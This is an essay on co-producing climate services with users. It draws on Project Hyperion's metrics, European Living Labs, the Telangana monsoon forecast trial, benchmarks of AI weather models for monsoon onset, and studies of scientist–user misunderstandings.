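Another method was to explore new data together. A scientist asked the managers about satellite estimates of terrestrial water storage, meaning all the water on and under the land. The managers replied that they predicted drought mainly with a 10-year measure of groundwater baseflow, the water that seeps into rivers from below. They found this data hard to collect and were interested in alternatives. The scientist explained that the satellite data seemed to predict groundwater flow well in some regions. The group kept baseflow as a metric and agreed to explore the satellite data as a possible substitute.

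The group also looked for analogies with metrics that people already liked. Scientists can describe a year's snow by fitting a triangle to a graph of the water held in the snowpack as it builds up and melts. The triangle gives six quantities: the size and timing of the peak, the rates of accumulation and melting, and the length of each season. The managers thought this was "nifty", and the group began to discuss whether something similar would work for rain. The discussion led to a set of metrics, provisionally called "rainfall geometry", that includes the start of the wet season, its length and its peak rainfall. Much of this result came from earlier rounds of direct questions, in which the managers had explained which features of rainfall mattered to them.

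Exploring new data and using analogies both start from something the scientists already have, so they may bring back the "supply push" that co-production was meant to cure. In *Information on climate service needs and gaps*, a later European project's review of climate services, Egan and Emerton (2025) warn against letting existing products influence what users say they need. Managers who have just seen a triangle for snow may well want one for rain, whether or not it would change a decision. The 1 July metric seems safer because the managers were already planning the year's supply around that date.

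### Rainfall curves or storms?

The groups also disagreed about which metrics the scientists should spend time on. Several managers wanted intensity-duration-frequency (IDF) curves, which show how often to expect rain of a given intensity and duration. An engineer can use these curves to find the three-day rainfall expected once in 25 years and design a drainage system to handle it. South Florida's design criteria for drainage and flood protection use these terms, so a forecast in any other form would need to be converted.

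The scientists preferred to study the frequency, intensity and rainfall of particular kinds of storm, such as tropical cyclones. This suited their expertise and models, but a manager can't size a drain from the number of cyclones. Jagannathan and colleagues describe such metrics as "upstream" of the decision, because they measure what drives the rainfall, not the rainfall that engineers have to plan for.

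The boundary spanners dealt with this by getting the group to agree on what "metric" meant. They used the hierarchy to separate decision-relevant metrics from upstream ones and to show how the two were connected. The managers could then see that a better understanding of storms might eventually make IDF predictions more accurate. The scientists could see why the research plan had to include the IDF curves, and that linking their storm work to those curves would make the work more novel and increase its impact.

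The plan included both kinds of metric, so neither group had to give up its own. This was easier than choosing between them, but it may only have postponed the choice. *Decision-relevant metrics for regional hydroclimate phenomena*, an earlier abstract about the project, describes two years of engagement and reports that the science team selected "a handful" of the metrics to evaluate in detail. If scientists make the final selection, they could still leave out a metric that managers need but modellers find dull.

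The distinction between upstream and decision-relevant metrics also applies to AI. A medical exam score is an upstream metric, since medical knowledge probably contributes to safe advice. The score would be more useful to a hospital if someone had shown how closely it is linked to the safety of the advice.

### Why one boundary spanner had to be a modeller

The boundary spanners had varying degrees of expertise in social science, climate science and adaptation, and all had worked on similar projects. They had to make sure that each group's comments changed the research plan and weren't just recorded in the minutes. According to Jagannathan and colleagues, agreements like the one on rainfall curves depended heavily on a boundary spanner with expertise in climate modelling.

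Later discussions were even more technical. The group had to settle model parameters, types of simulation, decision thresholds and the statistics for judging a model's performance. The paper calls these discussions "often painful" and reports that they were beyond the expertise of the boundary spanners who weren't modellers. A colleague who was a modeller could turn a manager's description of a problem into a quantity the scientists could use. In hindsight, the team thought a boundary spanner with expertise in water management could have been just as helpful and might have added metrics to the list.

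Two of the paper's three authors were boundary spanners on the project, so they were partly assessing their own work. They also had no comparison group that worked without a modeller. But their explanation is specific and plausible. It is hard to translate between two groups without knowing whether a statement from one gives the other enough to calculate anything.

### What the year of work produced

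Some of the metrics were already in engineering or hydrology manuals, but nobody had recognised them as useful tests of a climate model. For example, the seven-day, 10-year low flow appears on the lists for both the Upper Colorado and the Susquehanna, where managers use it for permits. In such cases, the scientists were mainly discovering what the managers already used. This was useful because a modeller who doesn't know that a river's discharge permits depend on its lowest week has no particular reason to check that week.

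The right metric also depended on the available information. Managers were content with monthly or annual runoff where climate data were scarce, but where they had more data they wanted finer detail, such as the largest flow over one or three days, or the runoff when snow is melting fastest. A list of metrics will therefore probably need revision as forecasts improve, even if the decisions stay the same.

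The approach has continued in HyperFACETS, another Department of Energy project, which assesses climate data partly with "use-inspired" metrics. This suggests that work with users did influence how scientists evaluate models. There is much less evidence about whether it improved managers' decisions. Jagannathan and colleagues document how people made the metrics, but the uses they list are potential ones that the managers identified. The study did not follow any agency to see whether it planned its water supply differently or with better results.

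### From obtaining metrics to defining them

Researchers in Malawi and Tanzania also found that they couldn't simply ask users for metrics. Vincent, Archer and colleagues (2020), in *Reflections on a key component of co-producing climate services*, describe looking for metrics to help with decisions about water and agriculture. They first expected to "obtain" metrics from users. As they learned more about how people made decisions, they came to see the task as defining them together with users.

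The researchers used four methods: open-ended interviews, a role-play workshop based on interviews, and two kinds of survey, which they call "prioritised" and "enhanced". All four were existing social science methods, but the researchers used them in a new way. For example, an interviewer can ask a farmer to list the climate information they want, or ask how they decided when to plant last year and work out from the answer what information might have helped. PreventionWeb's summary of the paper recommends combining several methods where possible, and questioning at every stage what counts as knowledge and how to produce it.

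The two projects make a useful comparison because their settings were so different. The difficulty seems to arise because few people know both the decision and the models, rather than because users lack training. Hyperion's managers were highly trained, and direct questions still fell short. In both the Hyperion paper and the work in Malawi and Tanzania, the researchers describe how they defined metrics but do not test whether the metrics improved anyone's decisions.

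A project in Malawi's tea sector went a little further. Researchers from the UMFULA project worked with large estates and smallholders on climate measures that could affect the yield and quality of tea. CDKN's *New evidence to better inform infrastructure investments in Central and Southern Africa* reports that this work enabled growers to identify suitable ways to adapt. But growers may not be able to afford these adaptations, and the adaptations may not work.

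### Letting users judge the forecasts

Users can also help judge forecasts, a practice some European projects call co-evaluation. I-CISK, an EU-funded project, set up seven "Living Labs" in the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Greece, Hungary, Georgia and Lesotho, where researchers and local organisations develop climate services together. CORDIS's *Innovating Climate services through Integrating Scientific and local Knowledge*, a progress report on the project, lists more than 50 organisations and 150 people taking part, with 15 services in development. One of the project's tools is the decision timeline, which researchers and users draw up together to show when in the year each decision comes up and which thresholds people use to make it.

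Werner, Dotta Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Value [def.]*, showed I-CISK users several common ways of scoring seasonal forecasts and interviewed them about each. The users found contingency tables, like the one for Finley's tornado forecasts, more informative than the other scores. They also liked seeing how the forecasts had performed in past events, which they could compare with their own memories. The discussions influenced how credible users thought the forecasts were and helped build trust. However, these findings are about users' opinions. More trust is an improvement only if the forecasts are good enough to justify it, so it is important that users see the false alarms as well as the hits.

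Users can also supply the baseline and the categories for scoring. *A framework for joint verification and evaluation of seasonal climate services* (Crochemore, Materia and colleagues, 2024) describes how CLARA, an earlier European project, did this with several services it had co-produced with dam managers, irrigation authorities and energy companies. For two hydropower plants in Colombia, the researchers compared the new forecasts with a model the energy company Enel already had. For a reservoir in Spain, they sorted the stored water into five operating states, from flood control through normal to emergency. A forecast that is slightly wrong about the volume but right about the state could still be good enough for the dam's managers. The services' skill and value varied. Crochemore and colleagues advise developers to plan such assessments early because so many people have to take part.

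The most detailed I-CISK example comes from Lesotho, a mountainous country where cold waves have killed people and livestock and cut off communities. The Lesotho Red Cross has a draft protocol that sets trigger thresholds, the forecast values at which its staff would begin to act. Egan, Baugh and colleagues worked on these thresholds with co-authors from the Lesotho and Netherlands Red Cross in *User-centred Evaluation of Cold Wave Forecasts for Disaster Risk Reduction in Lesotho* (2025). They identified past cold waves, graded the harm each caused, and looked up the temperature and snow on those dates in a reconstruction of past weather. They then adjusted the triggers to suit the forecasting system. In the highlands, the thresholds were a daily maximum temperature of 2°C and 1 cm of accumulated snow.

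Next, they measured how well old forecasts predicted the start of a cold wave and how far ahead staff could begin to rely on them. Four to six days ahead, the forecasts were good at predicting the start to within a day, but less good at predicting the exact date. They also gave relatively many false alarms, probably because the model predicted too much cold and snow on high ground. The Red Cross could not have learned this from an average temperature error. Whether it can tolerate the false alarms depends on its cost-loss ratio. Egan and colleagues suggest that future research should test whether waiting for a certain probability before acting would reduce the false alarms.

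Egan and Emerton report that, as of June 2025, none of the seven I-CISK labs had included information about forecast skill in its service, and only those in Georgia and the Netherlands planned to. Six did provide some information about uncertainty, which is different from skill. A forecast can give a 30% chance of drought without showing how often droughts followed such forecasts in the past.

Many users also had trouble acting on probabilities. Some labs used games and workshops to explain them, with some success, but in the Netherlands people who understood the uncertainty didn't necessarily accept it as part of their decision. Users had little guidance on what probability should trigger an alert. In Lesotho, the intended users of the drought service preferred not to see probabilities, so the service converts them into a yes or no. That can work for a single organisation with an agreed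 protocol, if the cut-off reflects its own costs. But users who can't see how often the forecasts have been right can't tell whether a service built around their decision is accurate enough to act on. Egan and Emerton worry that such users will quickly become disillusioned if it isn't.

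## Have forecasts tailored to users improved their decisions?

The best evidence that tailored forecasts have improved users' decisions comes from a randomised trial in Telangana, a state in southern India, reported in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave farmers a forecast of when the local monsoon would start. The farmers changed how much land they planted, what they grew and how much they spent, and on average their households ended the season slightly better off. The trial is much less informative about why the forecast worked, or whether farmers need to help design it.

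The trial's forecast suited planting decisions better than the one farmers could already get. The India Meteorological Department predicts about two weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, but that date has almost no correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere in India. The trial used the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's forecast for Telangana itself, which comes out about 40 days before the rains, when farmers can still change their crops or the amount of land they cultivate, or put their money into another business. In tests on 50 past years, the forecast was within a week of the actual start in 37.

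### The trial in 250 villages

Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 100 villages to receive the forecast, 100 to receive nothing, and 50 to receive an offer of insurance against a late monsoon. In May 2022, they asked each farmer to spread ten beans over the two-week periods of the local farming calendar, placing more beans on the periods when they thought the monsoon was more likely to arrive. They then offered the forecast in the forecast villages, and more than 85% of farmers took it. In June they repeated the bean exercise, and in November they asked about the harvest, spending and savings.

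The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon, starting between 11 and 19 June. An early monsoon usually means better harvests, especially of cotton, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected an early start and good news for those who had expected a late one. After the forecast, farmers' expectations were 26% closer to the actual start than those of farmers in villages without it, a difference of about two and a half days.

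The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers who had similar expectations but no forecast:

| | Expected an early monsoon (bad news) | Expected an average monsoon | Expected a late monsoon (good news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Share growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17.1 points |
| Spending on seeds, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
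| Harvest by weight | −25% | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

The strongest evidence is that farmers used less land after bad news, and grew more cash crops and spent more after good news. Several of the other differences, including all three for profit, could be due to chance. The opposite responses mostly cancel out when all the farmers are pooled, so researchers who looked only at averages might have concluded that the forecast had no effect.

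Burlig and colleagues had planned to divide the farmers into two groups, but changed to three because about 40% of farmers already expected the monsoon within the forecast dates, so the forecast was neither good nor bad news for them. Changing the groups after seeing the data can be a warning sign, but the reason here is sensible, and other ways of dividing the farmers gave similar results.

It's harder to tell whether the changes helped the farmers. Heavy floods hit Telangana in early July, and farmers who had planted more after good news had more to lose. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, good news raised the harvest by 57%. Their profits also seemed to rise by about $500, but this estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

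Across all the farmers, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7%, but this result is no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of welfare measures examined. An index of food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain that is barely statistically significant. The evidence that farmers changed their decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became better off.

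One correct forecast also can't show what happens in a year when the forecast is wrong. The historical record suggests that the forecast will be off by more than a week in about one year in four, and a farmer who has borrowed to plant cotton could then lose a lot. Averaging the gains and losses would require trials over several seasons.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. It gave farmers an earlier, more local forecast from a crop research institute they trusted, while farmers in the other villages relied on their usual sources, mainly each other. No group received the Kerala date in the same way. That date would probably have helped less, since it has so little to do with rain in Telangana, but the trial didn't test this.

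It is also unclear how much farmers valued the forecast. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that they valued it highly, on the grounds that they would pay as much for it as for the insurance. The 2025 paper describes both amounts as low. Farmers may have offered little because they expected to hear the forecast from a neighbour, so their offers don't reliably measure its value.

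### Workshops in Zimbabwe

An earlier study in Zimbabwe, by Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata, comes closer to testing participation. The researchers began work in four villages in September 2000. Many farmers there were sceptical of weather forecasts, according to IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005). Before the planting season, the researchers held short workshops for a randomly chosen cross-section of subsistence farmers. The science journalist Janet Raloff reports that the workshops covered the government's rainfall forecast, the reasons for its uncertainty, and planting strategies that might suit it.

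The project also tested whether farmers could understand probabilities by having almost 100 of them, from seven communities, play gambling games, according to an account published by Tudor Rose. The same account calls participatory communication "the major determinant" of whether farmers used the forecasts.

Choosing people at random makes it less likely that the workshops attracted only farmers who were already keen on forecasts. This gives some support to the claim that discussion helps people use forecasts. The evidence on harvests is weaker, because it compares farmers who chose to use the forecast with farmers who chose not to. The researchers measured each harvest against the same farmer's past yields, which accounts for lasting differences such as better soil. But a farmer who could afford good seed that year might have been more likely both to act on the forecast and to have a good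 harvest.

Some of the benefit may have come from the planting advice that the workshops also included. The farmers discussed a forecast that the government had already made, so the study supports involving farmers in communicating forecasts. It can't show whether they would have benefited from choosing what to forecast or how to score it.

### Which model is best for planting?

The monsoon benchmark shows how the choice of quantity and score affects which forecasting system looks best. Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested forecasts of the local, agronomic onset of the rains, partly because the Telangana trial had shown that farmers can act on such a forecast.

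The benchmark counts only wet spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon has reached Kerala since 1901. This removes about 74% of false starts but also excludes any genuine onset in May.

The researchers checked the forecasts against rain-gauge records from India. Most of the AI models were trained on rainfall data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with known errors in tropical rain, so checking against ERA5 could have hidden some of the models' mistakes. The researchers also started a forecast twice a week from early May, as a working forecaster might. Many tests instead start shortly before a known monsoon onset, which gives a model little chance to raise a false alarm.

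A forecast made up to 15 days ahead counted as correct if the predicted date was within three days of the actual onset, and one made 16 to 30 days ahead if it was within five days. The baseline was the average onset date in past years. Masiwal and colleagues focused on the core monsoon zone across central India, in states with more than 200 million agricultural workers.

Up to 15 days ahead, most models had an average error about two days smaller than the baseline's and missed fewer onsets, with a similar rate of false alarms. Beyond that, most were about as accurate as the historical average or worse, though IFS and the AI model GenCast kept some skill for about three weeks. No model was best on every metric and in every region:

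- FuXi did well on several measures, but in some years it didn't predict an onset at any point before the rains came.
- A related model, FuXi-S2S, beat the baseline on average error, misses and false alarms up to 15 days ahead, but its probabilities were worse than the baseline's.
- Over 30 days, IFS had a better Brier score than Google's NeuralGCM but was worse at ranking likely onset periods above unlikely ones.

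The choice of test years also mattered. When Masiwal and colleagues added 1965 to 1978 to the recent test period of 2019 to 2024, the models looked better, mainly because the historical average they were compared with was about a day less accurate. Some of the differences between models may be noise, because the recent period includes only six monsoons, too few for a firm ranking.

Meteorologists can also define onset by a change in the winds across the Indian Ocean and South Asia. This benchmark's index compares high-altitude winds with winds lower down. On this index, every model beat the baseline up to 15 days ahead, most by three or four days, and most still had skill at 16 to 30 days. A buyer who saw only the wind results could easily expect useful planting forecasts a month ahead, even though most of the models had lost their skill at predicting local rain by then.

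Large-scale winds are probably easier to predict than local rain, but this may not explain the whole gap. The researchers calculated the wind index from ERA5, which most of the models had also been trained on, but checked the rain forecasts against independent gauges. The two metrics therefore differed both in what the models had to predict and in how closely the test data resembled their training data.

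The benchmark helped India's agriculture ministry choose models for its 2025 forecasts, mostly by ruling some out. GraphCast wasn't good enough several weeks ahead, and FuXi missed too many onsets. Practical problems ruled out two others. FuXi-S2S couldn't be run in real time because its developers hadn't released the necessary code. GenCast had some of the best scores, but it took about 100 times as much computing as other AI models, so the researchers couldn't quickly test it on more years. That left NeuralGCM and AIFS, the European Centre's AI model.

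### What farmers can see for themselves

Beating the historical average is too low a standard once the season has started. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a region around 18°N where the rains haven't started by 26 June. The usual baseline, which they call static climatology, gives a 9% chance that they will start in the next week. This figure counts past years in which the rains had already started by 26 June, even though a farmer there can see that they haven't started this year.

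A farmer's updated chance is:

chance of onset next week, given no onset so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of no onset by today

In this region, a farmer who knows when the rains started in past years and sees that they haven't started yet would put the chance of onset in the next week at 42%. The two percentages imply that the rains start after 26 June in only about 21% of years, so a large share of the remaining probability falls in that week. If an AI model gives a 25% chance and the rains do start that week, the model will look better than static climatology, but a farmer who believed it would have been less prepared than one who relied on the 42% estimate.

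Aitken and colleagues built this updating into an "evolving-expectations" model, using 124 years of rain-gauge data. The model beat static climatology at every lead time from one to four weeks, and it also beat NeuralGCM's original probabilities, which were overconfident. After the researchers corrected the overconfidence, NeuralGCM did better than the evolving-expectations model in the first week, but not consistently at longer lead times. They concluded that the ministry shouldn't send out AI forecasts alone for more than a week ahead, because farmers who took them at face value could end up worse informed.

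They therefore combined the evolving-expectations model with rainfall forecasts from NeuralGCM and AIFS. For each of the next four weeks, the blend uses the wettest five days and the driest ten days that each AI model predicts. Past seasons determine how much weight each input gets. A predicted wet spell counts for more at times of year when the rains usually continue than when a dry spell often follows.

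For 2000 to 2024, the blend's one-week forecasts had a Brier score about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's and about 25% better than static climatology's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks. These figures may slightly overstate the blend's advantage, because the AI models had trained on many of the same years and the researchers had chosen the models partly for their past performance. In a test on the years 1965 to 1978, the advantage over the evolving-expectations model was smaller and lasted three weeks.

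The 2025 season was a harder test. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, but stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, and its Brier score was about 20% better than static climatology's. The ministry texted its forecasts to 38 million farmers every week.

Some messages came too late. In seven of the regions on the researchers' grid, each about 200 km across, the rains met the agronomic definition of onset before any forecast went out. Farmers in five more regions got a single forecast, one to three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues left these cases out of the scores because the model didn't cause the delay. That is fair when comparing models, but a good forecast that arrives late helps a farmer no more than one that misses the onset.

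### Changed decisions or better harvests?

Aitken and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, because one season's harvests and profits can be misleading. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and farmers pay for precautions. If the flood doesn't come, the farmers in a trial will have lost money, however many took part. The precautions may still have been a good choice, but showing this from profits would require results from many seasons and places.

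Profits can also fall when farmers use a forecast to reduce risk. A farmer might buy drought-tolerant seeds that yield less in a normal year but prevent a ruinous loss in a dry one. The Telangana results fit this argument fairly well. Farmers who got bad news seem to have made less from farming, yet they had the largest gain on the welfare index, at 0.14 standard deviations. Some may have moved money and effort into other businesses, but the estimates are imprecise.

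If a forecast's probabilities are reliable and the forecast changes which choice is best for a farmer, switching to that choice must improve the farmer's prospects on average. Under these conditions, the number of farmers who change a decision is a minimum estimate of the number who benefit, because some who keep their plans this year would change them after a different forecast. Decisions are also easier to measure precisely than harvests, which depend on pests, floods and much else, so a smaller trial may be enough.

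But the argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast. Suppose a farmer reads "a 30% chance of a false start" as a warning that the first rains will fail, and waits too long to plant. An evaluator who counts changed decisions would record this as a benefit. The evaluator would make the same mistake if the probabilities were wrong and farmers believed them. Evaluators therefore need to check separately that the probabilities are reliable and that people understand them. Aitken and colleagues tested reliability on decades of past seasons and used focus groups to improve the messages. But people who understand a message after discussing it in a focus group may still misread it when they get it as a text.

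The theory also assumes that one farmer's choice doesn't affect another's income. This is reasonable for a trial in 250 villages but more doubtful for a service with 38 million recipients. If a favorable forecast leads millions of farmers to plant more cotton, the price could fall, and some of them might have done better with another crop. The count also doesn't measure the size of each benefit, which a government needs to know to decide how much to spend on forecasts.

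Counting changed decisions would be an even riskier way to evaluate many AI tools. A hospital could count how often doctors revise a diagnosis after reading a chatbot's advice, but the total would include doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of that advice. The measure only works if there is already good evidence that the advice is reliable.

### From 38 million messages to the 2026 season

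Neither of the two monsoon papers reports what the recipients did with the 2025 forecasts. A survey could show how many farmers remembered the messages, understood them and said they had changed their plans. But without a similar group that received no messages, it would be hard to know what they would have done anyway. In a year when the monsoon stalled for two weeks, many farmers would have delayed planting without a forecast, based on the conditions in their fields.

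The Telangana results can't fill this gap because the two services were too different. In the trial, staff visited farmers, gave them one forecast about 40 days ahead and showed them a sheet with its track record. The 2025 recipients got weekly texts with probabilities for the next four weeks. The texts could be more useful because they were more up to date, but they came too late for some decisions about land and crops. We therefore can't assume that everyone who received a text had the trial's 7% gain in food consumption.

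In May 2026, India's Meteorological Department launched an AI monsoon forecast model (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). On 15 May the department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days earlier than usual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). The monsoon came late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*), and rainfall in June was erratic.

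Aitken and colleagues planned to publish the blend's forecasts during the 2026 season, as they had in 2025. Publishing them during the season lets anyone compare them with the rain that fell, without relying on the researchers to choose which ones to report. A good score in a second unusual year would strengthen the case for the blend's accuracy, but someone would still have to study the farmers to find out whether the forecasts improved their decisions.

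### Tailored, but barely co-produced

The Indian forecasts are more direct evidence for tailoring than for co-production, because researchers chose the onset date and the scores, and farmers mainly helped make the messages clear.

Farmers also had a small influence on the quantity. In focus groups, they said they generally don't regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, even when no long dry spell follows. Aitken and colleagues therefore decided to count an onset only after the monsoon had reached Kerala, since farmers were unlikely to act on an earlier one. The researchers might not have made this useful correction from rainfall records alone. But they were consulting farmers on a definition that already existed, and nobody tested whether the change led to better planting decisions.

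Co-production projects often judge their success by measures other than users' decisions. The European I-CISK project counted its participants and services and asked users which scores they found informative, while Project Hyperion listed its agreed metrics and their potential uses. These are reasonable checks of whether people worked together and found it worthwhile, but a project could do well on all of them without improving users' decisions.

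Trust is an especially ambiguous measure. Farmers in the Telangana trial hadn't helped to design the forecast, but their trust in it rose considerably over the season. A likely reason is that the forecast had been right. If trust rises during a co-production project, it may be hard to tell whether the joint work or the accuracy of the forecasts caused the rise.

Such projects rarely measure decisions, for good reasons. Hyperion's 12 water agencies were too few and too varied for a useful randomised trial. Some of their decisions, such as how to design a drainage system, may not show results for decades. Farmers are easier to study because there are many of them and they plant every year.

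A direct test of co-production could give some villages a forecast that researchers had tailored on their own and others a forecast that farmers had helped to define. The same organisation would deliver both with the same amount of explanation, so that the effect of extra attention from researchers wasn't mistaken for the benefit of a better metric. The trial would probably have to be larger than the one in Telangana, because the difference between two useful forecasts is likely to be smaller than the difference between a forecast and none.

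## What goes wrong between climate scientists and users?

The producers and users of a co-produced forecast have to agree on what it should contain before anyone can test it, and many projects have trouble reaching that agreement. The trouble comes partly from language, but a good deal of it also comes from what employers and funders reward and which users a project manages to recruit.

### "Downscaled climate projections"

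Requests for "downscaled climate projections" repeatedly caused confusion at GLISA, a programme whose climate scientists help organisations around North America's Great Lakes. Briley, Brown and Kalafatis (2015), in *Overcoming barriers during the co-production of climate information for decision-making*, explain that scientists use the phrase for climate model output at very high resolution, or output statistically adjusted to fit a region. Most of the people asking for it wanted a description of how climate change would affect something specific in their area, and some weren't asking about the future at all. Nearly all of GLISA's partners asked for historical information, and some of them needed nothing more to make their decisions.

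A scientist who took the request literally would have handed over a large set of numbers. GLISA's staff found such data useful in only a few situations, such as when a partner needed inputs for a hydrological model. The detailed maps that had impressed people were also less reliable than they looked, because many of the datasets lacked important information about how the Great Lakes shape the region's climate.

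Planners for Isle Royale National Park, on an island in Lake Superior, ran into this problem. The island's wolves were at risk of dying out, and new wolves could arrive on their own only by crossing an ice bridge in winter. The planners began with the average and spread of temperature and rainfall for the model grid cell that contained the island. But their dataset didn't represent Lake Superior's influence properly and didn't simulate lake ice at all. GLISA's scientists instead combined the large-scale warming in the models with local observations. This was enough to show, without downscaled data, that warmer winters would mean less ice and fewer crossings, so the park would have to intervene to keep its wolves if no breeding females were left.

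Even people who know which quantity they care about may not know what level of it matters. Project Hyperion's managers and scientists got stuck on what counted as "peak" streamflow, and Briley and colleagues describe a similar "infinite loop" in which users without a threshold in mind keep discussing more climate variables. GLISA's staff learned to ask first what already goes wrong and at what point damage begins. This lesson comes from reflections on their own work, without a comparison group, but Hyperion's team independently reached much the same conclusion.

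### When better data isn't the answer

Misunderstandings can also give people a reason to do nothing. On the Huron River in Michigan, dam operators had come to expect climate models to forecast high flows accurately. According to Briley and colleagues, this expectation let people argue that adaptation should wait for better data.

When the operators and scientists went through the past and projected rainfall together, they concluded that the major dams could probably withstand extreme flows. The river had 17 significant dams under 11 jurisdictions, and the real weakness was that, with few exceptions, operators in different jurisdictions didn't talk to each other. During heavy rain, each operator reacted to the water arriving at their own dam. The local watershed council responded by setting up regular meetings. The joint discussion was useful even though it didn't produce a metric, and a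 more accurate flood projection would have done little to help the operators.

Stormwater managers on the same river had a different problem. They found that the rainfall figures behind most local plans were more than 30 years out of date, and that state and federal agencies used the same figures in their guidelines for floodplain maps. The agencies' rules also didn't allow for future changes in rainfall. Even if the managers and scientists had agreed on an excellent metric, the managers might still have been unable to use it in the official maps. They took the matter to state and local officials, which probably helped more than asking for another dataset would have.

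### Scientists who picture users like themselves

Porter and Dessai (2016) pointed out that researchers had learned about the barriers to co-production almost entirely from decision-makers. For *Mini-me* (2017), they interviewed 45 people connected with the UK Climate Projections 2009, which show how the country's temperature and rainfall may change over the century. Fifteen were scientists at the Met Office, the national weather service that produced the projections. Another 15 were government officials or staff of the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), whose job was to bring scientists and users together.

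Water companies, transport providers and local councils were expected to use the projections, but 14 of the 15 Met Office scientists pictured the users as academics and consultants. Eleven felt they had never met any "real users". The officials and UKCIP staff reported that users wanted simple storylines and single values they could put straight into their existing decision processes. Building engineers also needed variables such as wind speed and solar radiation to assess how much energy a building would use. Only six of the Met Office scientists knew about these requests.

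Users got a set of probability distributions, with up to 10,000 versions of the future to draw on. One scientist recalled that few users had asked for anything like this, "but it was our judgment really". Users could also zoom in on their own area, as many had wanted, but confidence in the results was lowest at that scale, and they couldn't combine neighbouring locations into a larger area. Another scientist summed up the advice to users as "here's a map, but don't think of it as a map".

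The title *Mini-me* refers to a film villain's miniature clone, and to experts' habit of assuming that users think as they do. Porter and Dessai found several things that encouraged the habit:

- UKCIP had answered most questions about the previous projections itself and passed on only those it couldn't answer. The scientists therefore heard mainly from people with technical questions.
- A user panel met every three months for three years, but it favoured people who had used the previous projections. Researchers, water companies and other highly numerate users dominated it. Some members came only once, and others sent junior staff.
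- The Met Office's contract with the government called for "world-leading" science as well as policy-relevant science. Thirteen of the scientists said they had to meet targets such as publishing in high-impact journals, whose readers are mostly other scientists.

Hyperion's scientists may have felt a similar pull when they preferred studying storms to producing the rainfall curves that engineers needed.

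The scientists had reasons for resisting some requests. One complained that policymakers wanted a single number for the minister, which would have hidden how uncertain the projections were. A distribution also suits users with different cost-loss ratios, and leaving out wind data may be right if they aren't reliable. But none of this prevented the Met Office from offering simple storylines alongside the distributions. Twelve of the 15 scientists had little sympathy for people who found the projections impossible to use.

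The interviews cover only one national project and took place four years after its projections came out, so some memories may have faded. Porter and Dessai also suspect that scientists sometimes cite institutional constraints to protect their funding and independence. They mention a study of Dutch climate scientists who overcame similar barriers because they badly wanted people to use their work, even if that meant sacrificing world-leading science. The Dutch example is encouraging, but a service that depends on scientists putting their careers second will probably be hard to staff.

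### Late users and short grants

Projects also tend to bring users in late. Alexander and Dessai write that climate services have often treated co-production as an "add on" controlled by the provider. In *User Selection and Engagement for Climate Services Coproduction*, Baulenas, Bojovic and colleagues (2023) found that users often take part only sporadically, and too late to change much about the service.

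They give the example of a project that sets out to improve the use of ten-year forecasts in farming. The users explain that yields depend on the climate in the months before the harvest, so a seasonal forecast would help them more. If the team hears this early, it can change its goal, but if it has already spent its grant on ten-year forecasts, it will be tempted to find a use for them.

The quality of climate services has been rising but their use hasn't kept pace, Baulenas and colleagues write, citing *Climate services promise better decisions but mainly focus on better data* (Findlater and colleagues, 2021). The Huron River cases suggest one reason, since better data couldn't change the rules or make the dam operators talk to each other.

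Short grants make it harder to fix such problems. *Co-production of climate services* lists staff turnover and the end of project funding among the reasons joint work loses momentum. If the people who defined a metric leave, their successors may not know why it has a particular threshold or whether it still suits the decision. However, *Climate services for adaptation*, Lucas's thesis based on 30 interviews with practitioners in Canada, contrasts that country's established, continuing services with the short projects that researchers often describe.

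AI may make it harder to turn a project into a lasting service. Larosa and colleagues note that AI systems are cheaper to prototype but more expensive to run. A grant could pay for an impressive demonstration and leave a public agency with running costs it can't afford.

### The people who turn up

Joint work takes time, so it suits users who are interested, well staffed and comfortable with data. Some European projects give their closest collaborators titles such as "superusers" and "champion users". Baulenas and colleagues see these labels as recognition, but warn that scientists often lack guidance on choosing a wide range of users.

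Convenience also influences the choice. One project is using Barcelona, where part of its team is based, as a demonstration city. This is sensible on a tight budget, but a service designed with a large city's staff may not work in a small town that has no climate specialist. Baulenas and colleagues recommend choosing representative cases when a service is meant for wider use. They also propose that project teams define their goal, location and users in steps, then revisit each choice with the users they recruit. These guidelines seem reasonable, but the paper doesn't test whether they lead to better services.

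The users who do take part can tire of it. Only a few people in any one town make decisions that depend on the climate, and several research projects may want their time. An agency that has been through several rounds of workshops without getting anything useful has good reason to decline another.

Health researchers have argued more sharply about these drawbacks. In a 2019 commentary, *The dark side of coproduction*, Oliver and colleagues warned that the "usual suspects" can take over discussions, and that partners can use research to justify the status quo or decisions they have already made. They added that useful research can lack originality, which is a problem for scientists whose careers depend on new findings. Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, replied that the commentary had defined co-production too broadly. This objection is fair if some of the drawbacks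 came from projects that only consulted people, but supporters of co-production could also use it to explain away any failure by saying that the project wasn't really co-production.

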